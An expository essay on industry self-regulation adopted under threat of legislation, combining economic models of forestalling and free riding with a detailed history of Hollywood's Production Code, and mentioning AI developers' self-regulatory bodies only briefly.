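# Industry self-regulation created under threat of legislation, from film codes and nuclear operators to AI labs

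## What self-regulation under threat of legislation is

Industry self-regulation means rules for a whole industry that its own firms write, and that the firms themselves, or a body they fund, enforce. Film studios, distillers, chemical makers and nuclear plant operators have all set up such rules, and in 2026 companies that build the most capable AI models planned a standards authority of their own. Many of these codes date from a moment when a legislature, a regulator or the police looked ready to step in. Part of the firms' purpose was then forestalling, which means adopting a private code in order to make legislation less likely. (Forestalling has nothing to do with federal preemption, the American doctrine under which national law overrides state law.)

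Governments often have reasons to accept the bargain, and *Self-Regulation* (Ogus 1997), a survey of the law-and-economics literature, lists several. People inside a trade know it better than civil servants do, so an industry body spends less on devising sensible rules and checking that firms follow them. It can also amend its rules faster, and the industry pays its costs. But an industry body that writes the rules, judges breaches and punishes them answers to no electorate, and its members can use "quality" standards to keep rivals out and prices up.

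### Where the boundaries lie

Ogus describes self-regulation as a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that produces results firms would not reach by each acting alone in the market. Because the constraint must be collective, Meta's rules on what people may post do not qualify. They are one company's policy, however many people they affect. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would drop its fact-checkers in the United States (Álvarez Ugarte 2026, *Ruling by bullying*), and no other company had a say in the decision.

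Lobbying also differs from self-regulation, even when a trade association does it for all its members, because it aims to change what the government does rather than how the members behave. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel 2010) excludes lobbying from its definition of private governance. In practice, the two can be closely connected. Internet companies and their associations lobbied against SOPA and PIPA, two American anti-piracy bills that failed in Congress. Major internet companies later adopted some of the provisions voluntarily, as Álvarez Ugarte notes, and that is much closer to self-regulation.

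Technical standard-setting can look the same from outside, because firms also meet and agree on rules, but they have less reason to cheat. A manufacturer that departs from the common design of a USB plug mostly hurts itself, because other firms' cables won't fit. A code of conduct requires firms to give up something profitable, so each would gain by breaking the code while the others follow it. Accounting standards fall somewhere in between. Private experts draft them and European authorities endorse them, which *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl 2008) cites as a case of public backing for private rules. But a company with bad results has a motive to bend them.

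Two further arrangements, co-regulation and supervised self-regulatory organisations (SROs), involve the state. Under co-regulation, the law sets a duty and an industry body works out or enforces the details. British law, for example, makes the regulator Ofcom responsible for standards in broadcast advertising, and Ofcom leaves the everyday work to the Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds. Some writers use the term more loosely. Álvarez Ugarte applies it to the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which require platforms to assess their own risks. An SRO is an industry-funded body with rules and sanctions for its members, and it is supervised if a public agency reviews its rules and decisions. The standard example of a supervised SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokerage firms. It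 submits its rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers can appeal its penalties to the Commission.

None of these borders is sharp. Ogus places these arrangements on two scales, independence from government and legal force. Legal force ranges from binding rules, through codes that apply unless a firm can show it met the goal another way, down to ostracism alone and purely voluntary standards. An industry body can also move along both scales over time, usually when a government loses patience with it.

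### Kinds of threat

Here, a threat is credible when firms consider law, regulation or prosecution likely and damaging enough to act on. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, adds that such a threat always contains a promise. The legislator will pass an adverse law unless the firms change their behavior, but promises not to if they do. Without the promise, firms would gain nothing by complying early.

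A pending bill is the most concrete form of threat. Its text is public, so firms can estimate what it would cost them and see which concessions might satisfy its sponsors. They can also count votes to judge whether it would pass and survive a possible veto. A legislative hearing is easier to arrange, but the threat is vaguer. At hearings in 2017 on disinformation in the previous year's American election, Senator Dianne Feinstein told the internet platforms that they had to do something about the misuse of their services, "or we will". She could make that threat without a draft law, but the companies could reasonably wonder whether one would ever appear.

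A regulator that publishes a draft rule is in a stronger position because it already has the legal power and needs no new vote, although a court may later strike the rule down. Regulators also make threats without drafting a rule. In the 1970s Richard Wiley, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, suggested that American broadcasters adopt a "Family Hour" policy for the sake of young viewers. The broadcasters, whose licences came from the Commission, quickly adopted the policy. Wiley later testified that he had only offered some thoughts. The law professor Tim Wu has defended such threats as better than a badly informed rule, or no action at all, when an industry is changing fast. Brito (2014) replied that Wu's thesis was wrong and dangerous.

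Local censorship works differently because the state is already acting, though only locally. If each city or state runs its own board, a film or magazine that passes in one place may be cut or banned in the next. Firms then fear the inconsistency as much as the strictness, and may find a single national code of their own less burdensome. Criminal prosecution needs no new law either. Álvarez Ugarte separates threats of enforcement from threats of regulation because the offence is already on the books, and the uncertainty is whether the police and prosecutors will pursue a given company. A private code cannot repeal the offence, but it can give the authorities a reason to leave cooperative firms alone.

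All these threats trouble lawyers because they can bypass the usual checks on legislation. Halfteck points out that a legislator who gets results by threatening does not need a majority and avoids court scrutiny and the risk of a presidential veto. Officials can therefore sometimes obtain by threat what they could not lawfully enact. American courts try to separate permissible persuasion from unlawful coercion. According to Álvarez Ugarte, courts in Europe and Latin America have not treated the legality of such threats as a problem.

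Threats are also poorly documented. Álvarez Ugarte counted 92 events in a federal court's account of contacts in 2021 between the Biden administration and social media companies. They included 51 emails, 14 meetings, two calls and 23 public announcements of various kinds. The court drew this record from a lawsuit that accused the government of coercion, and critics say that it misrepresented some of the messages, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. But if even roughly two thirds of the pressure in a well-documented case was private, historians who look only for bills and hearings will miss threats that the firms clearly understood.

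### Disasters and boycotts

Disasters and boycotts also push firms towards common rules, and people often lump them together with threats of law. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. Unlike a threatened law, the damage a disaster does to an industry's reputation has already happened, and nobody can withdraw it in exchange for better conduct. The firms have discovered that they share a common fate, meaning that one firm's failure damages every firm in the industry.

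A boycott does include an offer, since the organisers will usually call it off if the company gives way. But it depends on customers who care and a brand they can recognise, so it tends to miss obscure firms that sell to other businesses. A statute also covers those firms, which matters because they could otherwise free-ride, benefiting from an industry code without bearing the cost of complying with it.

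These pressures usually arrive together, which makes it hard to explain why a particular code was created. An accident angers the public, the anger leads to hearings, and within a year or two the industry has a code. Its founders can attribute it to conscience, its critics to fear of Congress, and the industry's accountants to falling sales. Timing helps somewhat in separating these causes. If a code appears only after a bill is introduced, and firms neglect it once the bill dies, it probably owed more to the bill than to the accident.

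### What counts as success

An industry code can succeed at three levels: firms join it, firms comply with it, and the harm that prompted it falls. A code can easily succeed at one level without succeeding at the others. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, for example, the trade association required its members to agree to the codes but did not provide effective outside inspection or any means of punishing a firm that ignored them.

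The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in 1999, as the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* describes. They found that participating companies had worse environmental records than non-participants and were cutting their toxic emissions more slowly. This comparison alone cannot show whether membership made firms lax or whether dirtier firms had more reason to join, but a long list of members was no evidence of cleaner plants. The industry then introduced third-party verification and a system for disciplining members, and later research by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found participants more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. King and colleagues also found that the programme had raised chemical firms' share prices by calming public concern, which could in principle have happened without any change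 in emissions.

Companies can also comply with a code without reducing harm. Every brewer might obey a rule against cartoon characters in beer advertisements while teenagers went on drinking as much as before, because the cartoons never had much influence on them. And harm can fall for reasons unrelated to the code.

Firms that accepted a code to avoid a law may decide the code is no longer worth keeping once the threat of legislation has passed. Börzel similarly questions how long private contributions to the public good can last if they rest on cost-benefit calculations. A code that lasts isn't necessarily a good one, since it may survive for decades because it protects established firms from competitors.

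### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call the threat behind such self-regulation the "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase that goes back to the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Kazama, a Japanese scholar of governance, credits the idea to Scharpf's works of 1993 and 1997, while Börzel cites the 1997 book and a 1995 text that Scharpf wrote with Renate Mayntz. "Hierarchy" here means the power of legislatures and executives to decide a matter without the agreement of those affected. An industry is in this shadow when its private rules hold because the state would impose public rules if they failed.

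*Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (Scharpf 1993) makes the more general claim that parties achieve more when they negotiate within an existing structure. That structure may be a hierarchical organisation or a network of cooperative relationships that the parties have built themselves. So from the start, the argument allowed for agreements held together by something other than a superior authority.

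The thesis that grew out of this work has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, self-governance works only with a state threat behind it. Börzel explains that following a common rule costs money, companies have no public mandate that obliges them to spend it, and business associations can rarely punish members who cheat. The possibility of state intervention makes firms more willing to agree on rules and less willing to break them later. It follows that private rules are least likely to emerge where the state is too weak to threaten anyone, which is also where people need them most. In the weak form, self-governance works mainly under such a threat, but other pressures are sometimes enough.

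One clear counterexample would refute the strong form, but one is hard to establish because a legislature in a modern state could always pass some law, and a determined defender can claim that a threat of legislation lay behind any code. The strong form can be tested only if the threat has to be credible in the sense given above, which rules out a remote possibility of legislation. Not every failed threat counts against the strong form. Meyer describes a case in European freight transport where firms found the European Commission's threat very credible, but it did not have the predicted effect. The case shows that a credible threat is not always enough, but it leaves open whether firms would regulate themselves without one.

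The rival view is that reputation, insurers or buyers can discipline firms as the threat of legislation does. Börzel and Risse's *Governance without a state* (2010) argues that researchers have consistently overlooked such substitutes. In one of Börzel's examples, South African mining companies press one another to behave because a single bad firm can lower share values across the sector. Ogus mentions diamond traders, who have long kept order among themselves in a community small enough for informal control. In larger industries, the substitute probably has to include the power to deny a firm something it needs, such as theatres, distributors, shops or insurance. An insurer has that power because it can refuse to cover a careless plant. Whether insurers and buyers use it when no government is watching is an empirical question. Ogus reports that self-regulators in advertising and on commodity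 exchanges became aggressive only when they expected public intervention.

The relevant cases span about a century. The older ones are Hollywood's Production Code, the ratings for films and video games, the Comics Code, the American nuclear operators' institute, the tobacco and alcohol industries' advertising codes, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which deals with online images of child sexual abuse. The most recent are the Frontier Model Forum and the standards authority planned in 2026, both from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

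## Why a threat of legislation can make rival firms cooperate

Firms that compete for the same customers seldom agree to spend money on rules that those customers won't pay extra for. A threatened law can lead them to agree, because it would raise costs for all of them and no single firm can do much to stop it. Economists have worked out this reasoning mostly for pollution, where the code is a promise to cut emissions, but it also applies to film and advertising codes.

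### When a code pays

Let L be what the law would cost each firm, and c what the code costs each firm. Let p0 be the probability that the law passes if there is no code, and p1 the probability if there is one. Without a code, a firm expects to pay p0 × L. With a code it expects to pay c + p1 × L, since it doesn't get its money back if the law passes anyway. So the firm gains from the code when

c < (p0 − p1)L.

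Suppose a law would cost each firm 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, and a voluntary code costing each firm 30 would cut that chance to 10%. Without the code, a firm's expected cost is 60. With the code, it is 40, made up of 30 for the code and 10 for the remaining risk of the law, so the firm saves 20. Now suppose an election changes the legislature, and the chance of the law passing without a code falls to 30%. The expected cost without the code is then 30, while the expected cost with it is still 40. The code saves firms money only if the law's chance of passing without it is above 40%, which would explain why some voluntary programmes have lapsed when a threat faded.

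A bigger threat doesn't always help, because a firm benefits from the code only to the extent that the code reduces the threat. If legislators are so angry that the law has a 95% chance of passing without a code and an 80% chance with one, the code saves a firm an expected 15 and costs it 30. Legislators who want a code must therefore be able to hold back from legislating once they get it. Halfteck finds a promise to do so in every legislative threat.

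### The free rider

The condition shows only that firms do better if they all adopt the code than if none does. Each firm would do better still if all the others adopted the code and it did not. Suppose an industry has five such firms, and each one that doesn't adopt the code raises the chance of the law by 10 percentage points.

| Firms that defect | Chance of the law | Expected cost to a complying firm | Expected cost to a defecting firm |
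|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40 | – |
| 1 | 20% | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 30% | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 40% | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 50% | 80 | 50 |
| 5 | 60% | – | 60 |

The first firm to defect saves the 30 that the code costs but takes on 10 in added risk, for a net gain of 20. The other four each lose 10. Each firm gains the same 20 by defecting, however many others have defected, but if all five do so, each bears a total cost of 60 instead of 40.

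To keep firms from breaking the code, the industry needs a penalty of at least 20. If it catches only half of the firms that cheat, the penalty has to be 40. Such penalties are hard to impose because a member can resign instead of paying a fine, and antitrust law limits how competitors may jointly punish a rival. An industry body can enforce its code much more easily if it has the power to exclude a firm from something the firm needs.

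A government can do some of this enforcing by making its threat more abrupt. If a single defection raised the chance of the law back to 60%, a firm that defected would expect to pay 60 instead of 40, so firms would stay in the code even without a penalty. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) examines a threat of this kind, in which a regulator sets a target for the whole industry and taxes every firm if the industry misses it.

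In one model, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions cut from 20 units to 16, and will otherwise impose a tax of $4 a unit. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units and earn $64. If both cut to 8 voluntarily, each would earn $96. If only one cuts, it must go down to 6 and earns $84, while the other changes nothing and earns $100. Even then, the first firm is better off cutting alone, because it would earn only $64 under the tax.

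So the industry meets the target even though one firm free-rides. Dawson and Segerson generally found the same pattern with more firms, where only some of them make the cuts needed to meet the target. The firms as a group are better off than they would be under the tax, but the clean-up costs more than necessary, because splitting a cut between two firms costs less than having one firm make all of it.

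This is more hopeful than the table above, but it depends on the regulator having a measurable target and carrying out the threat if the industry misses it. The model in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* also shows the need for a target. If every firm benefits from an agreement whether or not it contributes, no agreement forms unless the regulator sets a target for the industry. A legislator who wants cleaner films or safer software has no measure as definite as a tonnage. Even in pollution control, free riding by small and medium-sized firms could make a whole agreement collapse, though it might do little harm to the environmental results, according to a European Environment Agency warning cited by Dawson and Segerson.

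### When firms gain and the public loses

The calculations so far include only the firms' costs. Suppose that the law would remove 80 units of harm and the code 30, and that the law would replace the code if it passed. Without a code, the law has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected reduction in harm is 0.6 × 80 = 48 units. With a code, that chance falls to 10%, and the expected reduction is (0.1 × 80) + (0.9 × 30) = 35 units. The code therefore saves each firm 20 but removes 13 fewer units of harm for the people exposed to it. The code would have to remove at least 44.4 units, approximately, to leave them no worse off.

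The firms' savings also count toward society's total. The five firms save 100 between them, so society as a whole loses only if a unit of harm is valued at more than about 7.7.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) reached a more favourable result. In its model, consumers can get a law only by organising, which takes time and money. The firms move first and restrain themselves just enough that organising isn't worthwhile. Both sides can gain, since the firms avoid a stricter law and the consumers avoid the time and expense of fighting for it.

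Using the numbers above, suppose campaigners have a 60% chance of getting the law if they campaign and no chance if they don't. Once a code has removed 30 units of harm, campaigning offers a 60% chance of removing 50 more, which is worth 30 on average. The campaigners will refrain only if the burden of campaigning is equivalent to at least 30 units. In that case, a 60% chance of removing all 80 units without a code would have been worth at most 48 − 30 = 18 to them. The code gives them 30 without a campaign, so the industry can prevent the campaign only by leaving them better off.

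In the first version of the example, nobody needed the campaigners' consent. The chance of the law fell from 60% to 10% for some other reason, perhaps because legislators lost interest once the industry had a code to show them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's result requires that the people who would push for the law decide whether the threat goes ahead, and that they know what the code actually achieves. It also assumes, generously, that the people who pay for the campaign are the same people who suffer the harm. In the second version, the harm removed still falls from 48 units to 30, so someone who lives beside the factory but gave no money to the campaign is worse off.

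Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, since people who already belong to a group can organise more easily. Releases fell more where membership was higher. This fits the model, but members of conservation groups also sue polluters, complain to plant managers and choose what they buy, and any of these could have produced the pattern. A research brief, *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, more directly separates the effect of the threat from that of voluntary commitments, and reports that the threat significantly reduced emissions while the commitments had little effect.

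Other economists have been less optimistic about the welfare effects of voluntary agreements. Hansen (1997) could not rule out agreements that both raise the industry's compliance costs and leave society worse off. Giving the legislature an effective veto reduces this danger in Hansen's models but does not remove it.

### Bargaining with a regulator

In the example, the firms write the code alone. If a regulator negotiates it with them, the regulator can refuse a bad offer on the public's behalf. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled such negotiations under a background threat of legislation. They found that when the regulator faces a single firm, there is always some agreement that both prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature.

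In the running example, a firm would accept any agreement that was sure to stop the law and cost it less than 60. A regulator who cared only about harm would reject any agreement that removed fewer than 48 units. Between those limits, the terms depend on bargaining power. If the firm can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer barely more than 48 units. If the regulator can, it will demand as many units as the firm can remove for just under 60. This is why Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements could be good or bad for the environment, depending partly on who holds the bargaining power and how large the threat is.

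The public generally gets better terms when legislation is more likely. If the chance of legislation rises from 60% to 80%, the regulator's minimum rises from 48 units to 64, and the most the firm would pay rises from 60 to 80. Segerson and Miceli found that if the probability is high enough, the agreement can reach the level of abatement that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed. They also found that free riding makes an agreement less likely when there are several firms.

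Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of the law as fixed, but Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, assume that the regulator must raise it by gathering evidence and persuading legislators. This gives a firm a reason to clean up a little before talks begin. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one, which weakens the threat before the two sides negotiate. In their model, the public ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing early. If the regulator skips the talks and goes straight to the legislature, the same early action makes society better off.

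This result depends on what the regulator can influence. When Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator affect the strictness of the law but not its chance of passing, early self-regulation made no difference to welfare. Still, the result suggests that a modest code announced just before negotiations deserves some suspicion.

### When governments prefer to leave the rules to industry

Firms will pay for a code only if they expect the government to hold off afterwards, so it matters when a government wants to leave the rules to them. Grajzl and Murrell (2007) studied this question in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, though they modelled formal delegation rather than codes adopted to forestall a law. In their model, the government first decides whether officials or the industry will fill in the details of a law, and then passes the law in outline. Nobody knows exactly how the law will work until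 it is in force. The industry can adjust the details more cheaply when something unexpected happens, but it also has more opportunity to bend them in its own favour.

The outcome depends on two quantities. Let u be the uncertainty about the law's effects (its variance) divided by the square of the distance between what producers and consumers want. Let a be the weight that the government gives to consumers, from 0 if the producers' lobby has bought it to 1 if it cares about consumers alone. Self-regulation is then better for society when

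u > a/2 − 3a²/4,

and the government prefers it when

u > ka²,

where k is a positive number that shrinks as the industry's advantage in adjusting the rules grows.

A government close to the producers (a near 0) will almost always let them make the rules, even in some cases where officials would serve the public better. A populist government makes the opposite mistake and keeps control when society would gain from delegation. Grajzl and Murrell expect this second mistake to be more common. Once consumers have more than two thirds of the weight, the right-hand side of the first condition is negative and self-regulation is always better, because the producers' influence then offsets the government's bias.

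That last result seems too favorable to industry, partly because of its assumptions. Grajzl and Murrell assume that self-regulation is easier to adjust than government regulation, and they set aside the problem of members who disobey their own association. Where such free riding is serious, the case for delegation is weaker than their formula implies.

The model predicts that common-law countries such as England will use self-regulation more than civil-law countries such as France, because common-law judges have more discretion, which makes the effects of a statute harder to foresee. Data on alcohol advertising rules give this prediction some support. The paper also identifies American farm programmes of the 1950s and 1960s as a case in which the government left too much to producers.

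A government that shares firms' interests is the most willing to leave them alone, but it is also unlikely to have threatened them seriously. If p0 is only 0.3, even a code that removes the threat completely saves each firm just 30, which is what the code costs, so adopting it brings no net gain.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that firms know how likely a campaign for legislation is. Firms usually don't, and economists have tended to think that a vague threat produces less self-regulation than a clear one. Segerson (2018) notes in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* that some scholars argue voluntary schemes work best alongside a strong regulatory threat. Lyon and Maxwell (2004) showed in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* that this isn't always so.

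In their model, campaigners decide whether to pay for a campaign, and the law then passes with some probability. When the law is more likely to pass, campaigning is more attractive, so the industry needs a stricter and more expensive code to prevent a campaign. This means c grows with the threat, whereas the simple condition above treats it as fixed.

For one set of values that Lyon and Maxwell's formulas allow, an industry facing a 12% chance of legislation voluntarily makes a sixth of the cuts the law would require. At 50% it makes none, because satisfying the campaigners would cost more than waiting for the legislature to decide. At 90% it makes eight ninths of the cuts. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an industry may act early, pause as the threat grows, and act again when a law is close.

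Uncertainty about the campaigners' costs can also raise or lower the industry's voluntary cut. In Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, the law would require a cut of 0.5. Greater uncertainty lowered the voluntary cut from 0.45 to 0.39 when campaigns were cheap on average, but raised it from 0.32 to 0.37 when they were fairly expensive, as insurance against meeting a group that could campaign cheaply. The threat of legislation may therefore contribute to a code even when legislation still looks remote.

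Firms can also lower p0 directly by lobbying. If a lobbying campaign costing each firm 20 would cut the chance of the law from 60% to 10%, each firm's expected cost would be 30, against 40 with the code, and the firms would have no reason to change their conduct. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models this influence as campaign contributions from the polluter to a legislator. In the model, the agreement isn't legally binding, so the regulator can punish a firm that breaks it only by going back to the legislature. A firm that cares little about future costs may sign an agreement it doesn't intend to keep, to gain time.

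Lobbying then weakens the law, and with it the punishment for breaking the agreement. Glachant found that the agreement does better than the law if the legislature is hard to lobby and the firm is patient. It also does better if the legislature is easy to lobby and the firm is impatient, mainly because the law would be so poor. When Glachant assumed that the firm would keep its word, the agreement always did better. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, in which environmental campaigners lobby against the polluter, reaches the same conclusion.

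Firms also differ in size and in how much they fear a law. Suppose the law would cost one large company 400 instead of 100. Defecting would save it the 30 that the code costs, but a 10-point rise in the chance of the law would cost it 40, so it complies even if there is no penalty for defecting. A small firm that would lose only 50 under the law gains 25 from the code and pays 30 for it, so it is better off without the code. An industry with one or two dominant companies may therefore establish a code more easily than one whose firms are similar in size.

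The firms keenest on an agreement won't necessarily set its terms. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the outcome depends essentially on the firm that takes the hardest line against environmental controls. Where large firms write the code, they may not mind if complying costs more than their smaller rivals can afford.

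## When a threat becomes credible: Hollywood's Production Code

Hollywood's Production Code comes close to an experiment on threats of this kind. The big film studios adopted the Code, a set of moral rules for their pictures, in March 1930 but applied it loosely until July 1934, when they began applying much the same text strictly. Since the wording had changed little, the difference must have come mainly from the pressure on the studios or the way they enforced the rules.

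### Censors before the Code

Chicago created a film censorship board in 1907, and several states and some ninety municipalities soon followed, according to American Heritage. Mutual Film, a Detroit distributor, challenged the Ohio board in court. According to the historian Clayton Koppes in *Show Stoppers*, its lawyers first lost with an argument about interstate commerce, then turned to freedom of speech, which filled 51 of the 63 pages of their Supreme Court brief. In 1915 the Court ruled unanimously for Ohio. It called films "a business pure and simple" and "capable of evil", so a state could inspect them before the public saw them. For the next 37 years, the industry had no constitutional protection against new censors.

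The censorship boards were expensive for a national business. The film historian Richard Maltby reports in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that companies made more than 60% of their American sales in places with official censors. A cut in one state could also affect its neighbours, because the companies' distribution regions often crossed state lines.

In 1922 the main film companies founded a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (known as the Hays Office), and hired Will Hays, the Postmaster General, to run it. His first big task was a Massachusetts referendum on a new state censorship board. The association spent an estimated $150,000 on the campaign, voters rejected the board by 563,173 to 208,252, and no state passed a major film censorship law afterwards. Lobbying cost the studios far less than changing their films would have. Hays issued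 a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" in 1927, but its compilers took it largely from what state and foreign censors were already cutting.

Sound made censorship more damaging to films. An exhibitor could cut a scene from a silent film without much harm, but a cut in an early talking picture put the voices out of sync with the image, so producers now wanted firmer advice before they started filming.

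### The Code of 1930

Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted the Code at the request of Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher of film trade papers. Its first principle was that no picture should "lower the moral standards of those who see it". Detailed rules followed on crime, sex, drink and many other subjects. Irving Thalberg, the producer who spoke for the studios, had written a rival draft that treated films as entertainment with no moral duty.

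The producers accepted most of Lord's prohibitions, but under a procedure that let them ignore the Code. They didn't have to send scripts to the Studio Relations Committee, which applied it. If the committee objected to a finished film, a jury of the studios' own heads of production decided the matter. Koppes points out that each juror knew the next appeal might be his, and that he would then need the others' votes. By October 1930 Warner Bros. was submitting neither scripts nor films.

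The lawlessness of these years is easy to exaggerate. Maltby argues that Hays and the Church both later had reasons to exaggerate it, since this made their 1934 reform look more dramatic. By the end of 1931, the Code had reduced censors' cuts by 30 to 50%, and the studios had already tightened the procedure once.

| | March 1930 | September 1931 | July 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending in scripts | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
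| Finished films | Studio responsible for changes | Office must approve | No release without a certificate |
| Disputes | Jury of producers | Jury, then the association's board | The association's board |
| Fine | None | None | $25,000 |

The 1931 changes came with a ban on new gangster films, and the studios turned to sex instead. Of 111 pictures in production in September 1932, 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit affairs. When Hays complained that summer, the film executive Joe Schenck replied that producers would abandon the Code if the association forced them to follow it, even if every state then set up a censor. Schenck may have been bluffing, but state censorship was lawful, familiar and already costing the studios money, and it had not made them obey their own rules.

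The Greta Garbo film *Queen Christina* shows how little the compulsory approval of 1931 meant. Its producer read the office's advice at the script stage and disregarded it. Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist who had taken over the office's work, wanted MGM to remove a long bedroom sequence and ruled that the film broke the Code. The producer appealed, and the jury overruled Breen. By then the film was already playing in New York. "I have no real authority to stop the dirty pictures," Breen complained, according to Thomas Doherty's *A Code Is Born* in Reason.

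### The pressures of 1933 and 1934

The studios were short of money. Weekly attendance fell from 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1932, according to *Surviving the Great Depression*, and Paramount lost $21 million in 1932. Paramount, Fox and RKO all went into bankruptcy or receivership in 1933, mostly because they had borrowed heavily to buy theatres. The shortage of money gave each studio more reason to break the Code, since a daring film brought in quick cash from the big city theatres, but it also left the industry as a whole less able to survive a new tax, a hostile law or a drop in ticket sales.

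The House Committee on Education held hearings on federal film censorship in 1914 (*Motion Picture Commission*) and 1926 (*Proposed Federal Motion Picture Commission*), but no commission resulted. In March 1934 another House committee took up a similar bill, H.R. 6097, which would have created a federal commission to inspect and classify films before they crossed state lines (*Federal Motion Picture Commission*, 1934). Church groups wrote in to support it. The Congressional Record (1934) lists a resolution from a Woman's Home Missionary Society among that April's petitions.

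The government had changed since 1926. Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, and by June the National Recovery Administration (NRA) had the power to approve legally binding codes for whole industries. The film industry's NRA code, signed in November, was mostly about wages and trade practices. It also gave official approval to block booking, which the major studios valued highly. Under this practice, studios sold films to theatres in packages, and a theatre could not choose among the films and often could not see them first. The administration could presumably withdraw its approval.

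In January 1934 Sol Rosenblatt, the NRA official responsible for films, told a Hollywood audience that he opposed government regulation of the content of films, but that unless the industry faced the facts it was "set for plenty of trouble". His speech contained both the threat and the promise that Halfteck describes. Less than a week later the association formally put Breen in charge of the office, and the trade paper *Variety* attributed the appointment to Rosenblatt.

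The Payne Fund, a philanthropic foundation, had meanwhile spent more than $200,000 on twelve studies of how films affected children. The researchers found that films could arouse emotions and shift attitudes, but that their main effect was to reinforce values the audience already held. Few people read the studies, but many more read *Our Movie-Made Children*, a sensational digest by the journalist Henry James Forman, full of young people's confessions of crimes and affairs that films had supposedly inspired. The research council behind the studies wanted federal regulation, and by the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organisations had passed resolutions calling for it. The research seems to have mattered mainly because it made a law more likely, since there is little sign that it stopped people from going to films.

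In April 1934 the Catholic bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members signed a pledge to stay away from indecent films. *Variety* guessed that half of America's 20 million Catholics might join. In Philadelphia the cardinal told Catholics to avoid all films. Reports at the time put the fall in receipts there at 40%, according to Maltby. Koppes gives 15 to 20% for the neighbourhood theatres, where the boycott had the most effect, and notes that independent owners ran most of them. Either loss would have alarmed the managers of a company in receivership.

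### Fear of law and fear of lost audiences

Historians disagree about what finally moved the studios. Doherty considers the federal government a more serious threat than the researchers, but thinks Hollywood had to satisfy the Church first, because it alone was driving away millions of customers. If the Church were satisfied, the other threats might recede. *Movies, Politics, and Censorship* (Black, 1991) puts more weight on the law. The Church was badly split over the campaign, and Hays might have been able to resist it. He accepted the Catholic offer because it did not call for federal censorship and left enforcement with his own office.

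Maltby also stresses government, but thinks the studios feared antitrust suits and a ban on block booking more than censorship, because either would have threatened their control of the market. Independent theatre owners were telling churchgoers that block booking forced them to show smut. Cleaning up the films was a concession the studios could accept, and it let them separate the moral complaint from the commercial one.

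The order of events supports accounts that emphasise the threat of legislation, at least for the first part of the change. The association's board pledged to enforce the Code properly in March 1933, on the eve of a national bank closure. Hostile legislation was in prospect, and the bishops had not yet organised anything. In its letters to studios, the office went from recommending cuts to declaring scenes inadmissible. By March 1934 Breen had won over most of the major studios. In April a producers' jury, working under the rules that had let *Queen Christina* through, rejected MGM's new Tarzan film. The Philadelphia boycott began only after 20 May.

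The boycott does seem to have finally made the studios comply. Breen and Quigley had planned from the start to aim it at cities where a major company owned many theatres, and Warner Bros., the last studio holding out, owned many in Philadelphia. On 13 June the board abolished the jury. The boycott's effect is hard to isolate, though, because the bishops had set up a film committee in November 1933 and producers could see a campaign coming. Complying also began to look less likely to hurt profits. RKO's *Little Women*, released that November, became one of the year's biggest successes, which suggested that wholesome films could sell.

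Part of the threat came from inside the industry. Breen helped plan the Catholic campaign while on Hays's payroll, and throughout May 1934 he sent the studio heads almost daily bulletins about how badly things were going. Hays warned the studio heads that the campaign could destroy them, but according to Quigley he privately welcomed it. The trade association's staff had an interest in making the danger look large, because the danger gave them authority over members who had ignored them for four years. The models of forestalling leave out this interest because they treat an industry as a set of firms facing an outside danger.

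### How the Production Code Administration worked

The board renamed the office the Production Code Administration and made Breen its director. Studios sent in scripts, and Breen's staff replied within 72 hours with a list of objections, which the two sides haggled over. Writers often left in lines they expected to lose so that they could trade them for others. The objections were technically advice, because Breen's only formal power was to refuse a finished film its seal, the certificate that every approved film carried. A studio that ignored the advice therefore risked the whole cost of the production. It could appeal only to the board in New York, where company presidents and financiers had less sympathy for producers than the old jury had.

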